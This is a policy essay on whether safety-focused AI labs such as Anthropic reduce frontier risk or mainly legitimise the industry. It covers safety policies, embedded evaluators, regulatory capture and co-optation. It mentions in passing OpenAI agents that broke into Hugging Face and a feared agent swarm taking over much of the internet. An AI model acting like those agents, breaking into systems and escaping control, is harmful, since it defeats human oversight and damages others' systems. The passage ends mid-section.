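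It is unusual for a company's head of alignment research to say this, and it makes it very hard to claim ignorance. The statement also shows that the talk of extinction is not only marketing, since few companies would choose to advertise the lack of a plan weeks before selling shares to the public. But Hubinger did not say that Anthropic had sped up the race, and he did not resign. He and Coxon agree about the size of the danger but seem to disagree about what would happen at the frontier if people like them were not there.

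## The case that careful developers at the frontier reduce the danger

Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic makes sense if someone less careful would otherwise do the work. The labs' defenders start from that premise. They argue that if powerful AI is coming no matter who builds it, a careful developer near the frontier can study the most capable models, show rivals that safeguards are practical, and advise governments with the authority of someone who builds the technology. If it gets ahead, it can also use its lead to work on safety before anyone catches up. A defender can accept only some of these arguments, for example by valuing the research but thinking the lead would be too short to matter.

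### Whether others would build it anyway

In 2022, before ChatGPT, most people who feared AI chose to work with the labs rather than campaign against them. They reasoned that public shaming would mainly hurt the companies that were responsive to it, which then meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed down, the lead would pass to companies close behind that took the danger less seriously, and perhaps later to China, where American regulations have no force. Open hostility could also have jeopardized the work of the labs' good safety teams, which had access to the newest models, and led the AI researchers whom the safety community hoped to recruit to see it as an enemy.

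Anthropic now applies the same reasoning to a pause. According to Futurism, the company wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that a meaningful pause would require several leading labs to act together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's explanation that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

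The premise that others will build advanced AI anyway has more evidence behind it now than it had in 2022. Anthropic first had its Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched them at exploiting software flaws. That puts a developer outside the founders' circle about eight months behind, at least on this skill. But the gap may be small partly because followers can learn from the leader. If Zarkesh is right that Chinese developers train on Claude's outputs, Anthropic's presence at the frontier has helped make its own premise true.

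Even someone who accepts the premise might think a lab should do more than race carefully. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) said he had no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he was confident that anyone who takes this on has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it.

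### What a careful lab can do from the frontier

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core views on AI safety* gave the need to study frontier models as a major reason the company exists. Anthropic argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems clever enough to deceive people or understand their own situation. The company doubted that anyone could solve such problems "from the armchair alone" and expected to make progress by trying methods on real models and revising whatever failed.

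The value of this research depends on how hard the problem is, and the essay considers three possibilities. If safe AI turns out to be easy, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If it is moderately hard, the company can find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them to others. If it is close to impossible, Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can stop the work. The defense is strongest in the middle case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reached much the same view from outside the company, arguing that Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder.

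In the worst case, where the safety problem can't be solved, a frontier lab's main contribution would be a believable warning. Amodei (2026) gave part of one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in that incident could take over much of the internet. The warning is somewhat believable because his company makes its money from better models. But he asked for time to solve the problem and did not say that it couldn't be solved.

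The same essay complicates the research argument. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If so, safety researchers had less to gain from the frontier in 2023 than his own company claimed that year. A defender can reply that a lab has to be at the frontier early to be there later, and that some of today's safety methods began on the weaker models. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that the early years served mostly to secure the company a later place at the frontier, and that the company added to the competition to get it.

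Researchers can also study frontier models without building them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. But METR had this access because the companies agreed, and testing a model is no substitute for being able to try different ways of training it.

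The race to the top is supposed to work through competition. Once a company sells a successful product with strict safeguards, its rivals can no longer say that such safeguards are ruinous, and customers, recruits and lawmakers can ask those rivals why they lack them. Amodei defended the idea on October 21, 2026, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He said the strategy is far more effective when the company using it is at the frontier, and listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer.

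Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. Until then, it let only a small group of partners use the model for cyber defense. Constantin reported that Amodei thought this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anthropic also blocks dangerous biology so strictly that biologists joke about it, and Amodei said rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. So Anthropic loses some customers because of the filter. A company worth around $1 trillion can evidently bear that, but a rival might conclude from the same facts that it should keep its own filter loose.

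Calvin also had a list of nine items, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a looser scaling policy, and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place," which expresses competitive altruism. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei called the first four items ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the last three better.

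Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but much weaker evidence of a race to the top, which depends on how rivals respond. OpenAI took the opposite position on one item, support for export controls.

Defenders also value the labs' access to government. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an outsider's reading of the strategy, describes the company as staying at the frontier to secure "a seat at the table." The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Anthropic has used this influence. Amodei said the company played a key role in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In 2026 Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft federal bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal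 affairs team, said in a statement that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals in the form of a bill (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

So Anthropic does have the authority that defenders claim for it. But the draft bill reflects badly on how the company uses that authority because, according to Calvin, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

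### How frontier safety policies spread

The best-documented test of the race to the top is the spread of frontier safety policies. These policies set out how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, calling it a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, sixteen companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

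The policies spread quickly, from one company to twelve in just over two years, and reached some companies not usually considered safety-motivated. But at least eight of the twenty companies that promised a policy had still not published one, and the demanding parts of the policies spread less widely than the easy ones. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Eight set conditions for when the company would stop developing a model, and the four that don't are from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. Only seven commit the company to tests that bring out a model's full abilities, and a dangerous model can pass tests that don't.

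Anthropic's closest competitors were the first to follow it with similar policies, as one would expect if they were copying it. METR found in August 2024 that the three policies it compared all tied stronger protections to thresholds of dangerous capability and set conditions for stopping. But long before Anthropic existed, OpenAI and DeepMind employed people who feared AI, so they might have written such policies anyway. The British government had also asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. The idea came from METR, though companies are probably more willing to adopt a small nonprofit's proposal once one of them has tried it.

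Government pressure explains the later adopters better than Anthropic's example does. The companies at the Seoul summit had promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. The timing suggests they were working to the deadline, whether or not Anthropic influenced them. More recently the pressure has become law. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk.

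A shared fear of catastrophe could explain some of what the companies' policies contain. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, which are the ones the safety community worries about. But that fear does not explain Cohere's policy, which covers matters such as insecure code and unlawful discrimination. Cohere seems to have adopted the format of a safety policy and filled it with its own concerns, as one would expect of a company responding to a request from governments.

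A defender could say that imitation and regulation worked together here. A legislature can more easily require what leading companies already do, because nobody can call it impossible. SB 53 came after two years of voluntary policies, and Anthropic backed it. The second goal in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that AI safety should become "a universal practice backstopped by law," which describes the same path. Without testimony from the legislators about whether Anthropic's example moved them, one can say at most that Anthropic probably sped up the first few policies and made the later law easier to pass. Even CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, thinks the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

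### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators are a more recent test. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and asked governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

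| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access for embedded staff | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, with no company veto | Each group publishes independently |
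| Company's powers | Can require redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms allow deeper evaluation. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the METR team has company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic cannot block the team's conclusions. OpenAI's terms bring in a wider variety of evaluators, and four groups are less likely than one to overlook the same problem. Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it if the report covers a model that the company is about to release.

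For METR's first big report under this kind of access, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

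The team learned things that outsiders could not have known. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same document, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company called it plausible that it had exceeded that figure. METR was able to make the difference public.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a good reason for a company worried about a race, but it would also cover almost anything a competitor might like to know, and readers cannot check how well it fits material they haven't seen. They must rely on METR's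 word for the conclusions and on its right to say when a finding depended on something redacted.

How far that word can be trusted depends on METR's independence. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thought the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. He added that METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially, but this doesn't address friendships. The public disagreement over the August figures is some evidence that METR's staff will contradict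 their friends. Gyges is right that METR lacks legal power, and Amodei concedes part of the point by asking governments to require such evaluators.

OpenAI's move came a month after Anthropic's, which is not long to negotiate four agreements, so OpenAI may well have started before October 15. It also had reasons to act that didn't depend on Anthropic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and it had already opened its internal models to METR in the spring. By October, companies had also pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Imitation, government pressure and fear could each explain the move, and the dates don't show how much each mattered. Anthropic did go first, and its announcement gave everyone else a set of terms to compare with OpenAI's.

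### A lead of less than a month

The last benefit, the chance to use a lead for safety work, is the hardest for defenders to support. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behavior that the company means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and "burn its lead" on alignment research. After that, it would let AI improve itself and gamble on a decisive act to end the danger. Anthropic has not published this as its plan. CA23 argues that, on current trends, the company will have a lead of less than a month to use this way.

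A month is very little time for this. METR took eleven weeks to assess one question at one company. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is more time than any lead of Anthropic's could provide. The Mythos delay lasted about four months, but Anthropic was only delaying a release. Holding back a finished model costs a company sales but doesn't slow the frontier, because the company can go on training the next one.

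*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) gave the fullest reply. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in AI safety, would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If nobody can get one, he argues, the careful companies should agree to stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasts, and release their systems at the last possible moment. He thinks even two months could be worth having, because researchers would spend them working with AI on the brink of superintelligence, which could teach them more than today's systems can. He calls the plan dangerous but says he knows of hardly anything better for a world without a pause. If a careful lab instead stopped alone, with no plan for what followed, the others would keep racing.

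Anthropic may be only weeks ahead of OpenAI, but if the two stopped together, their joint lead over everyone else would matter instead. The GLM-5.3 comparison suggests that their lead over Chinese developers could be several months, though it covers only hacking and the gap may close. Google and xAI are also in the race, and if either is close behind and refuses to stop, the joint lead would be almost nothing.

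Pooling also requires Anthropic to trust OpenAI, and the case for a separate, safer lab still rests partly on the founders' distrust of OpenAI's leaders. A defender can argue that OpenAI is careful enough to keep a bargain but too careless to be left in charge, since keeping a bargain requires much less care. Still, the worse Anthropic's staff think of OpenAI, the shorter the lead they can expect to use.

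Embedded evaluators could help verify a pause even if companies heavily redact their reports. METR now has staff inside both companies and could in principle tell each whether the other had really stopped, without revealing anything about how its models work. Amodei calls such evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He also warns that some of the agreements that would most slow frontier development are legally difficult for competitors to make and would need the government's support.

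## The case that safety work makes the industry acceptable

An outside evaluator working inside a lab can check whether the company keeps its promises. The company can also point to the evaluator to reassure nervous customers, investors or lawmakers. Some critics argue that safety organizations mainly serve this second purpose, which is called legitimation: making an activity that people might otherwise resist appear acceptable to the public, regulators, investors and recruits. This can happen without anyone being insincere, since a researcher's honest, useful work on AI safety may still help persuade a hesitant customer to sign a contract.

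On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

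The center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the signatories "a rare coalition," and they disagree about nearly everything else. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The philosopher Émile Torres regards that fear as part of a dangerous ideology. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the computing company Extropic, became known online for arguing that AI should advance as fast as possible. Some signatories, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also have their own AI businesses and may gain if buyers think less of Anthropic.

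The word "branding" makes this an accusation of safety-washing, which means claiming credit for safety measures that don't restrain what the company does. Scholars had earlier made the same complaint about corporate ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics-washing as the point where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint." Legitimation is broader, because real safety work can also provide it, and probably does so better than a sham would. Legitimation could therefore occur even if Anthropic's safeguards are sound, and proof that they are hollow wouldn't show that anyone had been deceived.

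### Reassuring the public and buyers

Hours before the listing, Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Nasdaq exchange that Anthropic differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture, Nolan reported. The company had defended itself in similar terms in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted a spokesperson as saying Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," and the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR and the British and American government institutes among the outside bodies that have tested its models. Those bodies test models to find dangers, but a company can also use their names as references.

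So Anthropic certainly offers reassurance, but it is harder to say whether anyone acts on it. A researcher could test this by giving purchasing managers identical descriptions of a model, telling half of them about the outside testing, and comparing how many in each group would buy. The record stock sale is much weaker evidence, since investors may simply have liked the company's growth.

The labs' defenders can't easily deny that safety work reassures customers, because their race-to-the-top argument depends on customers rewarding safety. Critics and defenders describe the same mechanism but disagree about whether it leaves customers more confident than the safeguards justify.

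Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, calls Anthropic the most insidious AI company in *Anthropic delenda est* because it has popularized the idea that superintelligence can be built safely, as long as Anthropic builds it. If she is right, Anthropic's reputation also helps rivals who take less care, since a public that believes safe superintelligence is possible has less reason to ban anyone from trying. Pollsters could test this by comparing support for a ban among people who know of Anthropic's safety work and similar people who don't.

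Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She also says it has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Buyers who hear "safe" may well think of chatbot errors. If so, tests of whether a model helps with bioweapons would reassure them about a danger the tests don't cover.

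### Recruiting likely opponents

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might go. An early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He then took a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, though he had shown the post to Open Philanthropy and to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. His move meant the safety movement lost an analyst who could judge Anthropic from outside, though he might make the company's product better behaved.

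When a lab hires someone worried about AI who would otherwise have opposed the industry, it gains a skilled worker and its opponents lose one. But many people who fear AI never meant to oppose the labs, and hiring them removes no opponent. Before ChatGPT, most of them preferred cooperation. Measuring the effect would require comparing people who narrowly won a job at a frontier lab with people who narrowly missed one. If those who missed out more often went on to campaign, advise regulators or refuse lab work, the labs are absorbing opposition.

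Recruits don't necessarily fall silent. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 lab employees endorsed the idea of pacing frontier development in July 2026. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning while still employed at Anthropic. Coxon is the most public case of recruitment failing to keep someone silent, but he trained models for three years before he objected, and the labs kept those models.

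Leaving can be expensive, and contracts can discourage former staff from speaking. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Coxon quit two months before his equity vested. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical dossier on Anthropic, reports that the company put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after OpenAI drew public criticism for a similar practice. These clauses are better evidence for the channel than the hiring is, because they have little purpose except to prevent criticism. But companies with no interest in AI safety use them too.

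### Shaping regulation

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, lists three conditions that make it more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows far more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask experts, who often work for the AI companies.

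Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, 10 described influence over academic research, and nine described companies managing the information that policymakers see. The experts mainly worried that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Interviews like these record what informed people believe about companies' influence but can't measure how much of it there is.

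Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For a given length of comment, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The team found little support for the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone. Companies could still influence policy through private meetings, or by shaping research before anyone cites it. Earlier studies that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, so a company may not need to cite much evidence to affect them.

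#### Which harms get attention

Safety organizations seem most likely to help the industry unintentionally by influencing which issues get attention. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, argues that AI governance suffers when superintelligence receives outsized attention. If legislators spend their hearings on extinction, companies may face fewer questions about discrimination, privacy or fraud.

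*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found that safety's share of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78 percent of the ethics papers. Some of that gap follows from the study's definitions, which classify harms to people and groups as an ethics topic. Safety papers grew from roughly 35 a year to about 1,300, but the total number of papers nearly tripled over the same period, so the number of safety researchers could have grown without drawing anyone away from ethics. Evidence of displacement would be researchers, grants or hearings that moved from ethics to safety.

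#### SB 1047 and outside audits

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it and, according to an opponent's account in *The past and future of AI safety*, "drafted the bill in all but name." If safety groups were working for the big labs, the labs would probably have liked the bill.

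OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did prominent academics and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support it if legislators made changes, such as dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred. The bill's author accepted many of the changes. In August Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, though he said the company wasn't certain. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

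The claim that large companies promote safety rules to keep out small competitors fits this case poorly. But legislators may have accepted amendments from Anthropic, because of its reputation for safety, that they would have refused from Meta. Or they may have thought the amendments sensible, or needed the votes. Only the legislators and their staff could say which, and their testimony would be the best evidence on whether a reputation for safety gives a company influence over safety law.

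Companies have resisted compulsory audits more consistently. In 2025 California lawmakers removed an outside audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before passing it. Technology companies had fought such requirements in other bills as too burdensome, and OpenAI had worked against them in the states. By November 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted outside evaluators, on terms the companies had helped to write. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yew and Judge (2025), who found that technical claims about safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI firms. A company would be using its evaluators this way if it cited them as a reason to reject a compulsory audit. OpenAI is the company to watch for this, given its record, whereas Anthropic has publicly asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab.

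#### The opposite complaint

Other critics fear that safety advocates will get rules that are too strong. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) responded that his company believed in speaking honestly about both risks and benefits, and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance.

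Matthew Petti developed the complaint in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), an essay for the libertarian magazine Reason. He argues that would-be regulators, some of them leaders of the AI industry, want to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly." He says a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend itself against harmful uses. Petti borrows a phrase from Torres to call the quarrel between the labs and their fiercest critics a "narcissism of small differences," because both sides expect superintelligence and share philosophical assumptions about it.

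Petti's main illustration is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known safety advocates. In the happier one, the American government consolidates the labs under presidential control and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. That scenario does sound like a monopoly, but the laws that safety advocates have actually supported are different. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties fall on the leading companies rather than on startups. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, calls the technology industry "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. Petti's argument is stronger against a future licensing system, under which only a few approved companies could train large models.

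### Warnings as advertisements

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. A measurement can also be read both ways. METR's finding about Anthropic's faster pace alarmed people who fear recursive self-improvement, but an investor deciding whether to buy the shares could read it as an independent estimate of productivity, more believable than anything the company might have said about itself.

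A model's danger can even make it more appealing to buyers. Anthropic held back the Mythos models as a genuine precaution and lost sales by doing so, but the decision also advertised the models' hacking ability to security departments around the world.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can look for this effect by comparing the share price just before and after an evaluator reports a dangerous capability, and doing the same for general warnings of extinction that contain no news about capabilities. If the price rises only after the capability reports, investors are valuing the capability. A rise after both would support the idea that fear itself attracts investors.

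Events in September 2026 suggest that talk of extinction is bad for business. Johnston cites polling from Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in the week after Coxon's resignation than in the year before it, and many lawmakers began calling for regulation. Soares, writing as So8res, describes a television interview that month in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had really been criticizing Anthropic in particular. Soares considers this evasive, and it would be a strange response if talk of extinction helped to sell AI.

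### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied how an organization makes itself acceptable. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods and sell electricity in a poor part of the South. Powerful local interests could have fought the new federal agency. The TVA's leaders promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, and they handed much of the farm program to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges' agents had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers.

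The new allies defended the TVA in Washington, and the TVA made concessions in return. Its agricultural staff sided with them against another New Deal agency, one that helped poor farmers. The TVA also dropped a policy the allies disliked, which was to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. No one at the TVA had set out to make these concessions, and Selznick, who drew on Merton, treated them as an unanticipated consequence of a reasonable decision to seek local support.

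He used the term co-optation for the process by which an organization absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to avert a threat. In informal co-optation, the organization quietly shares real power with people strong enough to hurt it, as the TVA did with the Farm Bureau's allies. In formal co-optation, it gives outsiders a visible place and some responsibility but little power, as the TVA did with the local farmers' associations it organized. METR's staff at Anthropic resemble the farmers' associations in one respect, since they have desks and a right to publish but no vote on what the company releases. Unlike the associations, they can embarrass the company.

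Selznick's study also suggests that the larger party does not always absorb the smaller one. In its first years Anthropic drew its staff, some of its money and many of its ideas from the safety movement, and in 2021 it might have seemed that the movement had acquired a lab.

### The money from the listing

The stock market listing made Anthropic a possible funder of that movement. The company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes where some of the new wealth may go.

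| Source of money | Size | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80 percent of their equity | $112 billion at the offering price | Not binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of the company's shares, or about $75 billion at the same price | Planned |
| Gifts of shares by employees, which the company matches | Unknown; there are 5,300 employees | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
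| The early investment of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund Coefficient Giving | Unknown | Transferred to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 |

The founders' pledge alone is about fourteen times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. Much of the new money will go to global health, animal welfare and other work unrelated to AI, and at least one founder will reportedly donate to the Trump administration's savings accounts for children. But even a small share would transform AI safety, a field in which a $30 million grant was once remarkable. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization "might grow a lot."

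Pollard wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake so that they wouldn't profit personally. The move achieves that, but it does less about institutional interest. The causes the undisclosed nonprofit supports will have more money if Anthropic prospers, and so will any charity that expects a gift of shares. By late November, the fall in the share price since the offering had reduced the value of the founders' pledge by about a third. A safety group that hopes for such a gift has a reason, however slight, to hope that nobody stops Anthropic from growing.

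Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. The closeness also embarrasses some company leaders. Amodei, who is considered a key figure in the movement's early days, now denies any link with it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

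Co-optation through philanthropy could happen without any donor giving an order. Employees who believe in Anthropic's approach will tend to give more to groups that test models or study alignment than to groups that want frontier labs shut down. After some years the favored groups would have much larger staffs, and the movement's average opinion would have shifted without anybody changing their mind. This difference in growth would be weak evidence of co-optation by itself, because the donors might be right about which groups do more good. Tracking the same groups over time would provide better evidence, by showing whether they drop demands for binding limits once they receive or expect Anthropic money.

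So far, critics with ties to the movement have been outspoken. The Center for AI Safety received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, and still led the campaign against Anthropic just before its listing. METR accepts no payment from Anthropic. But it may be too early to judge, because most of the shares haven't been sold or given away yet, and the TVA's allies took years to change it.

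### Plots and by-products

A cruder version of these arguments spread in the autumn of 2026, as the labs' warnings grew more urgent: the companies warn of catastrophe to hype their products, distract people from present harms, or get competitors banned. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander calls all three explanations "clearly false" and argues that these would also be very stupid corporate strategies.

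Whatever other purposes Amodei's warnings serve, he didn't invent them to sell shares in 2026. The best evidence is that he was discussing the risks of AI years earlier. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

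Alexander also shows that people with no AI product to sell share the fear. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, turned to activism in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, another of its inventors, is a slightly weaker example of an unaffiliated expert because he had worked for Google for a decade, but he resigned in order to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

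This refutes the claim that the fear began as a plot. It doesn't refute the claim that safety work makes the industry acceptable, which is about the work's effects rather than anyone's motives. A warning that someone has sincerely repeated since 2013 can still impress a customer in 2026. Sincerity probably helps, since customers and recruits are more likely to trust a company whose leaders feared the technology before they could profit from it. Outside experts share the fear, but a company can still benefit from being the one that appears to listen to them.

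Even if safety work does make the industry acceptable, this effect may not count as latent. Merton's stricter definition requires that participants fail to recognize it, and Anthropic's staff can hardly have missed the public accusation that more than 1,000 people have now signed. Less visible effects, such as legislators trusting an amendment because of who proposed it, are better candidates for latent functions.

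### Who makes the accusation

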